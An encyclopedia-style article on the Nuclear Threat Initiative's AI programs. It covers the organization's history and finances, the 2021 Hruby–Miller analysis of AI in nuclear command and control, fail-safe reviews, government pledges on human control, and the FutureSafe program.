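# The Nuclear Threat Initiative's AI Programs and the Staff Behind Them

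## What the Nuclear Threat Initiative is and how it came to AI

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a nonprofit organization in Washington, D.C., that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers and, in recent years, the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). CNN founder Ted Turner, who died in 2026, and former Democratic senator Sam Nunn of Georgia started it in 2001. NTI has no official powers. Its staff study risks, bring together officials, companies and scientists, and press governments to act. Its AI work came out of two older programs and still covers two subjects, AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons and AI that might help someone make a biological weapon.

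### A private body in a government field

Nuclear security is mostly the responsibility of states, and the founders first wanted to know whether a private group could do much about it. Nunn and Charles Curtis, a former US deputy secretary of energy, began a feasibility study in July 2000, according to *Turner and Nunn Take on Nuclear Threat*, a notice from Harvard's Belfer Center. Six months later they had decided that a private group could. Turner, Nunn and Curtis announced the new organization at the National Press Club on January 8, 2001, according to NTI (2021). Turner pledged $50 million a year for five years.

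Turner (2001), in *Statement by Ted Turner on the Announcement of the Nuclear Threat Initiative*, argued that people had stopped thinking about nuclear war when the Cold War ended, although the United States and Russia still kept nearly 3,000 weapons each on high alert. He pointed to the crash of a Concorde airliner and the sinking of the Russian submarine Kursk, both in 2000, as proof that advanced technology fails, and he thought an accidental nuclear exchange was possible. He listed the decay of command and control systems among the newer dangers. The fear that machines in nuclear systems might fail therefore dates from NTI's founding, and it now extends to AI.

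Turner wanted to abolish nuclear weapons but did not ask Nunn to pursue that. Nunn's charge was to take "pragmatic and effective steps" against the threat, on the reasoning that people who disagree about abolition can still agree on the next precaution. At the launch, Nunn, who ran NTI until 2017, called $50 million a year "small potatoes" beside the problem but said NTI could find niches and act as a catalyst, according to *Nuclear Threat Initiative Launched* (2001) in the specialist journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*. He also wanted NTI to emphasize action, which NTI took to mean that it should not become another Washington think tank.

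### Legal form, money and programs

NTI is a 501(c)(3) organization, the American legal category for charities, so donors can deduct their gifts from tax. ProPublica's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc*, an entry in a database of nonprofit tax filings, places it among arms control and peace groups. A board drawn largely from former officials, diplomats, business people and scientists oversees it. Christine Wormuth, a former secretary of the army, has been chief executive since November 2025.

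NTI takes no money from the US government. According to its *2025 Impact Report* (2026), individuals supplied 47 percent of its income in 2025, foundations 31 percent, corporations 19 percent and foreign governments 3 percent. Its donors include the British and Canadian foreign ministries, the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of AI safety work.

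The rule lets NTI lobby Washington without also being its contractor, but it leaves NTI dependent on private donors, who can change their minds. In early 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of the main supporters of the field and of NTI, announced that it would stop funding nuclear work. In *AMA*, an online question session from her time as NTI's president, Joan Rohlfing (2021) cited the foundation's estimate that its grants had made up around 45 percent of philanthropic money for civil society groups working on nuclear issues. She expected staff cuts across the field and some closures.

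NTI spent $23.2 million in 2025, less than half of what Turner promised per year in 2001, even before inflation. Four programs carry the policy work:

- NTI | bio, formally Global Biological Policy and Programs, is the biosecurity team and the largest of the four, at $4.8 million.
- The Global Nuclear Policy Program ($3.6 million) deals with the weapons themselves and the policies that govern their use.
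- Nuclear Materials Security ($3.2 million) tries to keep the ingredients of a bomb from thieves and from states that might divert them.
- FutureSafe, the program on AI and emerging technology that NTI launched in 2025, cost $851,168, or about 4 percent of the total.

Most of the rest went on communications, management and fundraising, with a smaller sum for a new office that works with Congress. The FutureSafe figure is a poor guide to how much NTI spends on AI, because NTI's international expert group on AI and biology belongs to NTI | bio and has no separate line in the published breakdown. FutureSafe is also a recent addition to the list of programs. The Scoville Fellowship's undated *Nuclear Threat Initiative*, written for prospective fellows, lists an office of Scientific and Technical Affairs as the fourth program.

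### From nuclear weapons to AI

NTI's nuclear staff came to AI through broader work on computers. Before NTI had a separate AI program, it had a study group on cyberattacks against nuclear weapons. The group's report, *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, examined four scenarios for such an attack and recommended ways to reduce the risk while the United States modernized its arsenal.

Most of these worries concern nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that warn of an attack, support decisions and carry orders to nuclear forces. In outline, satellites and radars pick up a possible launch, officers judge whether it is real, a leader weighs the options and decides, and communication links take the order to the crews. An early error is passed on to the later steps, and there may be only minutes to catch it. Rohlfing described tens of thousands of people in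 the decision and launch process and hundreds of thousands of technical components.

Rohlfing estimated the chance of a catastrophic nuclear event at about 0.5 percent in an average year. If that rate held constant, the chance of at least one in a century would be roughly 39 percent. She did not expect it to hold constant. When she wrote in December 2021, Russian troops were massing on the border of Ukraine, and she thought the risk might be ten times higher. No data could yield such a figure, and she called it a judgment based on 35 years in the field and on the record of accidents and false warnings. The estimate shows why NTI cares about small improvements in the reliability of these systems, and why it would worry about a new kind of component whose failures are hard to predict.

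The usual safeguard, called "human in the loop", is a rule that a person, not a machine, decides on nuclear use. The rule doesn't limit how much of that person's information has already passed through software, which may have ranked the threats or filtered the warnings. A person can therefore follow the rule and still base the decision on a machine's mistake.

NTI's broader remedy is the fail-safe review, a comprehensive, independent and periodic check of the safeguards against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use of nuclear and related systems. The US government carried one out between 2022 and 2024, which NTI credits to its own advocacy. In 2025, NTI promoted the idea to experts and former officials in India, Pakistan and China.

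NTI also saw AI as a way to reduce nuclear risks. When a participant in the 2021 session asked which risk-reducing technologies most excited her, Rohlfing said that in the nuclear field it was machine learning combined with the growing supply of data, which she called "potentially game changing". FutureSafe continues this interest. Its aims in NTI's *Announcing FutureSafe* include new AI tools to detect the spread of nuclear weapons and verify agreements, as well as an account of the risks and opportunities of AI in weapons modernization.

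### From biology to AI

Turner's launch statement had one sentence on biology, which said the effort had to include biological and chemical weapons as well. Nunn had been thinking about the subject for longer. Margaret Hamburg, a former health commissioner of New York City and the first head of NTI's biological program, said in an interview with NTI (2021) that Nunn knew how large some Soviet biological weapons programs had been and suspected that parts of them survived. He also saw that advances in biology might put dangerous agents within reach of terrorists.

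Hamburg and her colleagues then widened the subject, treating deliberate attacks, laboratory accidents and natural epidemics together because much the same systems detect and contain all of them. As a result, NTI, which had its roots in arms control, also took up public health. One of its first ventures was an emergency fund for outbreak response at the World Health Organization. By the time of its *2002 Annual Report*, NTI had a separate biology division, alongside divisions for Russia and its neighbors, other regions, and the United States.

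International law on biological weapons rests on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which came into force in 1975 and forbids states to produce or stockpile biological and toxin weapons. Unlike the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, it has no inspectors, and its members have only recently returned to discussing verification. At their working group meetings in August 2025, NTI | bio proposed ways to make biological research more transparent. NTI | bio also started a pilot project that uses AI to search public information for signs of illicit weapons work.

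The BWC binds states, but companies and universities do much of the relevant science. In 2018 NTI | bio therefore began the Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative (BIRRI), a standing series of meetings with scientists, companies and funders, on the premise that biotechnology was advancing faster than governments could oversee it. That premise applied even more strongly to AI, and NTI | bio was already meeting with many of the relevant people.

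Their subject was "AIxBio", the intersection of AI and the life sciences, which involves more than one kind of software. A general language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns mainly from text and code. It can explain a technique, find a paper or suggest why an experiment failed, and using it takes little training. A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as protein and gene sequences, and predicts or designs new ones. Its user normally needs training to set up the problem and a laboratory to use the result.

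The fear is that a language model might give a beginner some of what experts already know, and that a design tool might let an expert make something worse than nature has produced. These risks are becoming less separate because a language model can now run a design tool for a user. Safeguards are also uneven, and NTI estimates that fewer than 3 percent of biological AI models have any protection against misuse.

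Developers and outside groups run capability evaluations to test what an AI model can do, including whether it could help someone cause biological harm. *Building a safer world through innovation, cooperation, and action*, NTI's introduction to itself, gives as a headline figure that AI outperformed 94 percent of PhD-level virologists in one such evaluation, a benchmarking exercise in April 2025. The result is striking, though already old for this technology, and it compares only performance on a test. It would take a laboratory study to find out whether a person with no training could use such a model to grow and handle a virus.

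### The AI work in outline

NTI's statements of purpose changed along with its work. In 2002 they covered nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In December 2021 Rohlfing still described the mission as nuclear and biological. The current wording adds "emerging technology threats" and no longer mentions chemical weapons. By the time NTI adopted this wording, it had published the first paper in the series below.

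| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 2021 | NTI publishes a paper on AI in nuclear weapons systems. |
| 2024 | The International AI-Bio Forum, an expert group on the risks of AI in biology, meets for the first time. NTI \| bio later renames it the AIxBio Global Forum. |
| 2025 | NTI launches FutureSafe, and a study from the program follows in November. |
| 2026 | The Forum issues horizon scans, which are regular reviews of new developments that may change the level of risk. On the nuclear side, NTI puts forward a proposal on fail-safe reviews. |

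Most of the available information about these steps comes from NTI itself. Its *Financials* page has its annual reports and its yearly Form 990, the return that American charities file with the tax authorities. The rest comes from program pages, staff interviews and the blog *Risky Business*. Outsiders covered the launch in 2001, and rating services assess how NTI is run. In *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc*, for example, Charity Navigator checks, among other things, whether a committee oversees the audit. There are few outside assessments of the AI work.

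NTI's account is good evidence of who met, when and to discuss what, because the other participants could contradict it. Its claims about results deserve more caution. For example, NTI writes that a Chinese government document on arms control from November 2025 reflected its progress on fail-safe reviews, because the text mentions preventing unauthorized or accidental launches. NTI had held a workshop in Beijing the month before, but the timing alone doesn't prove influence, since Chinese officials could have had their own reasons for that language. NTI's dates also need some care, since it lists the launch of the AIxBio Global Forum among its 2025 achievements, although the group had first met a year earlier under the older name.

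## AI in nuclear command and control: from the 2021 paper to the 2026 call for fail-safe reviews

In August 2021, NTI published its main paper on AI in nuclear weapons systems, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, by Jill Hruby and M. Nina Miller. Hruby had directed Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers US nuclear weapons, and Miller had been an intern at NTI. They thought it inevitable that states would consider AI for their nuclear forces, since most were modernizing their arsenals while AI was improving. They wanted to know which uses would make nuclear forces safer and which would make war more likely. Governments publish little on the subject, so Hruby and Miller inferred most of the uses from how nuclear forces work and how AI was being used elsewhere. They looked ten years ahead, to about 2031.

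The 2021 paper defines AI as two kinds of software. In rules-based AI, people write if-then instructions, as they do for an aircraft autopilot. In machine learning, a program finds patterns in large amounts of data and returns a probability. Rules-based software fails in conditions nobody wrote a rule for, and a trained model fails when events differ from its training data. Engineers call this brittle failure, because the software may work well until it suddenly fails badly. Nuclear planners have little data on the events they most need to recognize, so they would have to simulate much of the training data.

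Hruby and Miller listed other weaknesses. An enemy can poison a model by adding bad examples to its training data, or spoof it with inputs that look normal to a person. Engineers often can't tell why a model gave a particular answer. People are also poor at judging how far to trust a machine. At first they tend to reject advice that goes against their experience (the trust gap), and later they tend to accept advice even when it contradicts their own expertise (automation bias).

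### Reliable communication

Every step from warning to launch order depends on communication links. In 2021, the American links were part of a command system that was more than 30 years old and contained over 200 separate systems. Hruby and Miller thought AI could detect intruders on the network, much as spam filters and antivirus programs have done elsewhere since at least 2005. They thought it could also monitor the links continuously and reroute messages when an attack cut some of them.

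AI in a defensive system can help warnings and orders get through, but it also gives attackers a new target. Someone who tampered with the software or its incoming data could hide a missile launch, and a third party could send fake signals of an incoming missile as a diversion. Even a good system can miss an attack that exploits an undiscovered flaw.

Hruby and Miller thought the technology would probably improve strategic stability, meaning the absence of pressure to strike first or build more weapons. A government that trusts its network has less to fear from hackers, and hackers have less reason to attack it. American and Russian doctrine both allow a nuclear response to attacks on critical infrastructure, so a network that recovers quickly gives leaders a reason to wait before retaliating. The benefit would shrink if only one side had such defenses. Hruby and Miller advised militaries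 to try the technology on less dangerous networks first.

### Early warning

In the American early-warning system, satellites detect the heat of a missile's rocket, and ground radars then track its path. Analysts at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, compare the satellite and radar data before they alert military and political leaders. In Russia, an automatic alert goes straight to the leadership, while a duty officer can use a separate channel to argue that it is a mistake. A leader has about 15 minutes to decide whether to launch while enemy intercontinental missiles are still in flight.

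AI could combine the satellite and radar data with other intelligence, compare a heat signature with earlier launches from the same place, and separate warheads from decoys. NORAD was reportedly already working on such a system, Pathfinder, with the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. The case for AI is stronger with hypersonic missiles, which maneuver in flight and which ground radars detect late. To track them, the United States would need many more sensors in orbit, which would produce more data than people could read in time.

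AI could give decision makers a fuller picture and perhaps a few extra minutes. The main danger is a wrong answer that nobody catches. Real training data are sparse, tests are expensive, and an officer may have no time to reach an independent answer. Hypersonic missiles add to the difficulty because tracking one for longer improves the prediction of its target but leaves less time to decide.

Hruby and Miller wrote that in 2021 nobody had an AI system transparent enough for this work or an established way to test one. Some officers wanted to go ahead anyway. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress in February 2020 that for missile detection people should be "on the loop" instead of in it, supervising the machine but not making each decision.

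Hruby and Miller expected AI to improve stability when used with existing satellites and radars, provided that operators managed the risks. They were much less sure about using it with large new sensor networks. An American system that tracked hypersonic missiles would give Washington more warning, but Russia, which says it built its hypersonic missiles to get past American defenses, would see the system as a step toward shooting them down.

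Satellites that could spot launch preparations would similarly give notice of an attack but also threaten the truck-mounted missiles that China and North Korea count on to survive a first strike. Either country might respond by building more weapons or by planning to launch on warning.

### Why most alarms would be false

Because real attacks are rare, warning of them is harder than a system's accuracy suggests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system examines 10,000 heat sources a year, including space launches, missile tests and fires. It wrongly reports an attack for 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones and catches 99 percent of real attacks, which come once in 100 years.

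Over a century the system examines a million events. It raises about 1,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.99 true ones. Any single alarm therefore has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, even though the system correctly identifies 99.9 percent of harmless events.

If p is the share of events that are attacks, s the share of attacks the system catches and f the share of harmless events it wrongly flags, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real as sp / (sp + f(1 − p)). Here p is one in a million, so f would have to fall to about one in a million for half the alarms to be real.

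Analysts avoid much of this problem by asking for a second kind of evidence, such as radar. The table shows how much that helps, again with invented numbers.

| System | False alarms per century | True alarms per century | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, wrong on 1 harmless event in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.99 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| AI alone, wrong on 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.99 | about 1 in 100 |
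| AI wrong on 1 in 1,000, plus an independent radar check that wrongly confirms 1 false alarm in 100 | 10 | 0.98 | about 1 in 11 |
| The same, but the radar check wrongly confirms half the false alarms | 500 | 0.98 | about 1 in 500 |

A radar check that is independent of the satellite data helps more than a tenfold improvement in the AI, but most of that benefit disappears when the radar and satellite systems make the same mistakes. If AI combines satellite and radar data, as has been proposed, a single model trained on one set of simulated attacks might misread both in the same way, and officers would think they had two independent sources when they had only one.

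An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis. If the chance of an attack in a given week rose to 1 in 100, about 1 alarm in 20 from the first system in the table would be real. Even that figure assumes the error rate stays the same, which it may not. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that little data from nuclear crises exists, so a system trained on other crises is more likely to misread the signals. The error rate could therefore rise just when leaders are most inclined to believe an alarm.

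### Decision support

Once leaders accept that a threat is real, they need to know what else is happening and what they could do about it. AI is good at searching large amounts of material for the parts that matter. The Pentagon's Project Maven, begun in 2017, used it to pick out frames of drone video for people to examine. A similar tool could show a president that no massive attack was under way when social media suggested otherwise, and Hruby and Miller thought that might ease some of the pressure of deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

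The case for using AI to generate response options is weaker. Ordinary programs can already calculate blast and radiation for a given target and weather, and a study by the research organization RAND concluded that militaries were less likely to build AI directly into NC3. AI might help by playing out a conflict against itself to estimate the next several moves, but its estimates would be only as good as its rules and data, which might reflect a mistaken idea of how an adversary thinks.

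Hruby and Miller worried most about errors from outside the nuclear system. In 2020 General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that NC3 would operate in "significant elements" of JADC2, the Pentagon's project to connect its conventional forces. Analysts widely expected JADC2 to use AI. A mistaken assessment from conventional software could therefore reach people deciding about nuclear weapons.

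The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* describes two more dangers of such connections. An adversary might attack conventional command systems and appear to be attacking the nuclear arsenal as well, or someone might misconfigure software meant for conventional operations and cause an accidental nuclear launch. Hruby and Miller thought decision support would improve stability if militaries checked what passed between the two systems and trained people to doubt it.

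### Automated retaliatory launch

The Soviet Union deployed the only known system for automated retaliation, Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", in 1986. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the leadership failed, authority passed to duty officers in an underground bunker. They could launch rockets that transmitted launch codes to the missile silos. Analysts widely believe that Perimeter needs a human to authorize a launch.

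Hruby and Miller gave three reasons why a state might want something similar. It might fear that a first strike would kill the only person who can order a launch, have a small arsenal that it expects to lose unless it fires quickly, or decide that modern attacks leave people no time to think. The military educators Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made the third argument for the United States and proposed an AI system with responses decided in advance. AI could run such a launch sequence and, in the longer term, choose the targets.

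The benefit would be deterrence, since an enemy certain of retaliation would be less likely to strike. But an error could start a nuclear war, and a duty officer is only a partial safeguard. Anthony Barrett, a risk researcher, suggested that Perimeter might mistake a meteorite strike for American warheads. It might also react if terrorists cut its communication lines.

A state that fears losing its leader has a slower alternative to automated launch. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral, proposed that a president decide, while missiles appeared to be in flight, what the military should do if they exploded and the president died. The military would carry out the order only after confirming several nuclear explosions and waiting some hours. This plan removes the need for speed, which is the main advantage AI offers here. Hruby and Miller rated automated launch the riskiest use of AI in NC3, advised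 states to avoid it, and found it difficult to say why a nuclear war would be better fought at machine speed.

### Autonomous nuclear-weapon systems

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target without meaningful human control. By that definition, no nuclear weapon is autonomous today. A ballistic missile flies without further orders, but people have already chosen its target and course. The closest cases in 2021 were two nuclear-powered Russian projects that would carry nuclear warheads, the Poseidon underwater vehicle and the Burevestnik cruise missile. Hruby and Miller judged that Poseidon was probably semi-autonomous, with its detonation point chosen before launch. The United States planned to fly its B-21 bomber without a crew only on conventional missions.

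AI could steer such a weapon around obstacles and missile defenses on long routes. A state that trusted its weapons to get through would feel less pressure to use them early, and more accurate weapons might let it keep fewer or smaller ones. But software in 2021 still had trouble identifying objects or navigating without GPS, and attackers can jam or fake GPS signals cheaply. A weapon that could loiter and change course would also be hard for an adversary to predict, and the adversary might assume the worst. Hruby and Miller thought this unpredictability tended to cancel out the stabilizing effects.

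Hruby and Miller therefore proposed a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons until people understood the technology better. The policy experts Jessica Cox and Heather Williams had suggested a narrower rule, covering only weapons that nobody could recall or redirect in a crisis. Hruby and Miller thought this rule might be appropriate once the technology had matured, but they expected a complete ban to be easier to verify. They would allow exceptions for some semi-autonomous functions.

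### The recommendations and what came of them

On Hruby and Miller's chart of benefits and risks, communications had the most benefit and the least risk. Automated launch and fully autonomous weapons were the riskiest and most destabilizing, with early warning and decision support in between. They made three recommendations:

- The United States should give priority to research on testing AI and making it fail safely, and publish the results where security allowed.
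- States with nuclear weapons should declare limits on AI. A state could promise that humans will always authorize nuclear use, that it will not develop fully autonomous nuclear weapons, and that its decision-support software will always offer non-nuclear options.
- Governments should discuss the subject with each other, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could make it a standing topic.

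Several governments have since promised that humans will decide on nuclear use. The promise about non-nuclear options is more unusual, because it concerns what the software shows a leader as well as who makes the decision. The permanent five have been slow to take up the subject. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, found that their joint dialogue of experts and young scholars on nuclear risks still did not cover AI. NTI returned to AI in nuclear systems in November 2025 with an interview study by FutureSafe. By then it had spent several years promoting another remedy that a government could use on its own.

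### Fail-safe reviews

NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* gives three examples of safeguards that a fail-safe review covers. Permissive action links are coded devices that a crew must activate before it can fire a weapon. An "arm/safe" switch physically prevents detonation even if other precautions fail, and the two-person rule prevents anyone from launching or detonating a weapon alone.

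The United States carried out its first such review in the early 1990s. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney appointed Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to lead it, with strong support from Sam Nunn, who then chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. Much of the 1992 final report remains classified. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) records that Cheney asked whether the command system could both prevent unauthorized use and carry out an authorized order reliably and on time. These aims can conflict, since an extra lock that stops a rogue officer may also delay a legitimate order.

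According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, the government later adopted safeguards that Kirkpatrick's committee had identified, but then went three decades without another review. Nunn called for new reviews in March 2020, in remarks for the 50th anniversary of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the European Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. NTI then worked with Congress, which ordered an independent review in its annual defense act in December 2021. The Pentagon confirmed in October 2022 that the review would cover the weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of an attack.

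NTI wanted the reviewers to hear from the private sector and scientists as well as government, and it wanted Congress to follow up on their recommendations. NTI reports that the reviewers briefed Congress on the result, but an outsider cannot tell from this how closely they looked at AI.

A government can carry out a fail-safe review alone, without a treaty and without revealing its secrets to a rival. Such reviews have become more attractive since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in early 2026. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, called worldwide fail-safe measures the best way to reduce the danger of nuclear blunders, which he thought new technologies such as AI were making more likely. Secrecy makes the reviews easy to accept, but it also prevents other countries from checking whether a review was thorough or whether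 the government acted on it.

In a December 2024 article for China-US Focus, Zhu Junwei described failures that had little to do with computers. In 2007 an American bomber crew unknowingly flew nuclear-armed missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, and investigators blamed poor training, discipline, supervision and leadership. In 1995 Russian leaders avoided disaster after a false warning because they had time to check it. Zhu's examples help correct the emphasis on technology, since better software would not have fixed the failures at Minot.

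Since 2023 NTI has tried to promote fail-safe reviews with three partners, the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), the European Leadership Network and the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group. A grant from the Peter G. Peterson Foundation has paid for the work. The partners have held workshops for China, India and Pakistan, and others with officials and experts from Britain and France. They also gathered signatures from 75 senior figures for a February 2026 statement, listed in APLN's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, that asked all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards. In April 2026 NTI brought together 25 experts and officials to discuss a US-China dialogue on nuclear risks, and the Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang spoke about the obstacles.

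These meetings show interest, and NTI's published workshop summaries let others see some of what participants said. But NTI does not report a completed review in any of the five countries, and its list leaves out Russia, which has Perimeter. Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister, helped lead the Euro-Atlantic group when it called for reviews in 2023, but his support is not evidence that the Russian government wants one.

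### Isabelle Williams on the limits of human control

Isabelle Williams, a senior director at NTI, connected the two lines of work in September 2026 in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. She agreed that humans must keep authority over nuclear decisions but argued that the debate had focused too much on this point. She wrote that AI is entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, so it can affect how leaders detect a threat, interpret a warning, judge an enemy's intentions and compare their options before anyone reaches the point of launch. She questioned how much control leaders have if they depend on AI assessments, or have so little time that they must.

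She also pointed out that companies are developing AI largely outside government control. The people building the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and nuclear operators and policymakers often do not understand advanced AI, so nobody is well placed to see where the new weaknesses are.

Williams wanted reviewers to stop assuming that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. She also wanted governments to learn where and how their nuclear organizations use AI. Together with the weaknesses Hruby and Miller described, these points give a fairly concrete idea of what an AI-informed review would have to examine.

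Reviewers would begin with an inventory, which would have to include software outside the nuclear command because commanders rely on so much of it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that the US Air Force alone owns over 100 separate NC3 systems, and that even the fullest descriptions omit many of the non-nuclear networks and sensors around them. For each AI tool, reviewers would identify whose judgment it informs and whether that person has another source of information.

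They would then test the tools on unfamiliar events and on data that an attacker had corrupted, and repeat the tests whenever a developer changed the model. To find out whether human judgment still counted, they could run exercises in which the AI gave a wrong assessment, and record how many officers noticed and how long they took. If nobody could design a convincing test for a tool, the reviewers might recommend leaving it out. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) argues for regular reviews, and AI strengthens that argument considerably. A 30-year gap between reviews was long for missiles and switches, and would be far too long for software that companies replace every few months.

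Williams's argument is weakest on how far AI has already entered nuclear work. She called its role in nuclear operations an emerging reality, but the wars she cited, in Ukraine and Iran, are conventional. Her wider point about dependence holds even if AI is still rare in nuclear systems, because a leader can depend on an AI tool used for conventional intelligence.

### What governments have promised

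In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, in a political statement with no means of verification. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes it as an agreement never to give AI the authority to launch, whereas Chatham House describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions. Taken literally, Chatham House's version would also exclude software that ranks a president's options. The difference matters to Williams's argument because she is concerned with the help a leader gets before deciding.

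In September 2024, at a conference in Seoul on military AI, 60 countries also endorsed human control where AI is used in NC3, including three of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Congress called for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions in its defense act for fiscal year 2025. The European Leadership Network (2025) thought that the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty implicitly agreed that humans must make the final decision, although all five expected AI to help them make it.

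Nobody has settled what the promise requires. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) found little clarity on how states define "human in the loop", "human on the loop" or "meaningful human control". The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that nuclear-armed states have not held sustained talks on how to carry out or enforce the principle. It recommends a formal and ideally binding commitment, along with technical talks on automatic "firebreaks".

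These promises partly answer Williams's argument and partly support it. A government that kept them would not build a fully automatic version of Perimeter, which would avoid what Hruby and Miller rank as the worst danger in NC3. But its president could still receive a false warning from an AI system and have only a few minutes to act on it.

### AI for warning but not for launch

Some specialists would allow AI to help detect an attack but keep it out of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, sees value in better warning. The United States plans for the possibility of launching on warning, which may leave less than 20 minutes to decide, and better detection could prevent close calls like some of those in the Cold War. But the Center also warns that using AI for warning is risky, because AI lacks real data from nuclear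 conflict and could fail in an actual one.

The line is sensible for deciding who has authority, but it is a poor guide to where AI can do harm. The system in the invented example above never chooses whether to launch, yet all of its danger comes from how people respond to its alarms. A high-confidence warning that leaves little time to respond makes some decisions much more likely than others. The case for AI in warning is strongest where it gives officers more evidence or more time to look for it, and weakest where a government uses the minutes saved to promise faster retaliation.

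*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, offers a more detailed test. It considers a use of AI less risky when little depends on it, people have time to review the result, clear criteria exist for judging it, and operators can isolate it if it fails. Using AI to warn of a missile attack does badly on the first two conditions. The article also suggests that AI could strengthen human control in some settings, and it calls international limits unlikely because inspectors could hardly verify them, even with very intrusive access.

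That doubt is a bigger problem for Hruby and Miller's proposed ban than for Williams's proposal. A state might agree not to build autonomous nuclear weapons, but its rivals would have trouble confirming what software its missiles carried. A fail-safe review avoids this problem because each state examines only its own systems.

### Is there much nuclear AI to review?

The Pentagon may give nuclear AI little priority, which could make a special review seem premature. Hruby and Miller noted in 2021 that the published research priorities of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office, included nothing nuclear. They also wrote that nuclear forces seemed to be adopting AI more slowly than the rest of the military, or perhaps more secretly.

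This is a fair reason to doubt that anyone is about to automate a launch, but it is much weaker evidence against the route Williams described. If the Pentagon connects nuclear command to conventional systems that use AI, AI will reach nuclear decisions without appearing as a nuclear project. An inventory would reveal that, unlike published priorities. If the inventory found little AI, it would have taken few resources and given reviewers a baseline for the next one.

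War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* goes further than Williams in criticizing human-in-the-loop rules. It proposes that states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch and judge every system against it, as regulators do for civil nuclear reactors. The limit would apply whether or not a system had a human in the loop. It would also let officials ask whether adding AI raised or lowered the risk, which a rule about human involvement does not address.

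The number is hard to calculate. Reactor engineers have long records of pump and valve failures, but nobody has comparable records for accidental nuclear launches, and a single assumption about how often officers overrule a machine could change the answer tenfold. A government could meet the limit by choosing convenient assumptions. Independent experts with access to classified systems would need to check them, and a fail-safe review is one of the few arrangements that provides for that.

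## FutureSafe: the program on AI and emerging technology

Ten months before her article on fail-safe reviews, Isabelle Williams was an author of FutureSafe's first study, which questioned how much human control can guarantee. NTI launched FutureSafe in early 2025 to examine AI alongside other technologies that companies are developing quickly, such as robotics, cheap satellites and sensor networks. Governments drove earlier upheavals in military technology, but companies are driving the present one, often without considering nuclear weapons at all.

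### How the program began

Members of NTI's Science and Technology Advisory Group, who come from universities, government and business, worried in their discussions that commercial innovation could undermine the American plan for nuclear modernization, which mostly replaces Cold War weapons with newer versions. They also doubted that a human in the loop would be enough if new technologies could corrupt the information that person relied on. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) say their study, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, built on these discussions. The discussions are less clearly linked to the founding of the program, since NTI does not say that the group proposed it.

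FutureSafe's first head was Dimitri Kusnezov, a physicist who had left a senior post at the Department of Homeland Security on January 10, 2025. The advisory group met on January 30, and NTI mentioned the new program in its account of the meeting. The members discussed biosecurity, AI in nuclear policy, the uncertainty AI brings to nuclear decisions, space technology, and the effects of a nuclear explosion far from the blast site. Kusnezov told them the surprises might come from "the blending of different technologies".

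Besides the work on weapons modernization and detection tools described earlier, the program's third nuclear aim was to identify risks and opportunities where AI meets other new technologies. NTI described FutureSafe as covering biology too, but the work on safeguards for AI in biology went to NTI | bio, an existing team under Jaime Yassif with a much larger budget. The 2025 study is almost entirely about nuclear weapons.

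### The Innovation Forum

NTI began holding public events on the subject a year before FutureSafe existed. On January 24, 2024, Ernest Moniz, then its chief executive, hosted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, at the first NTI Innovation Forum. NTI reported that Schmidt was "quite convinced" that the technology then in development would make extreme risk events possible within a decade. NTI's study *Global Security in the Age of AI* says Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and it uses that commission as the model for its main recommendation.

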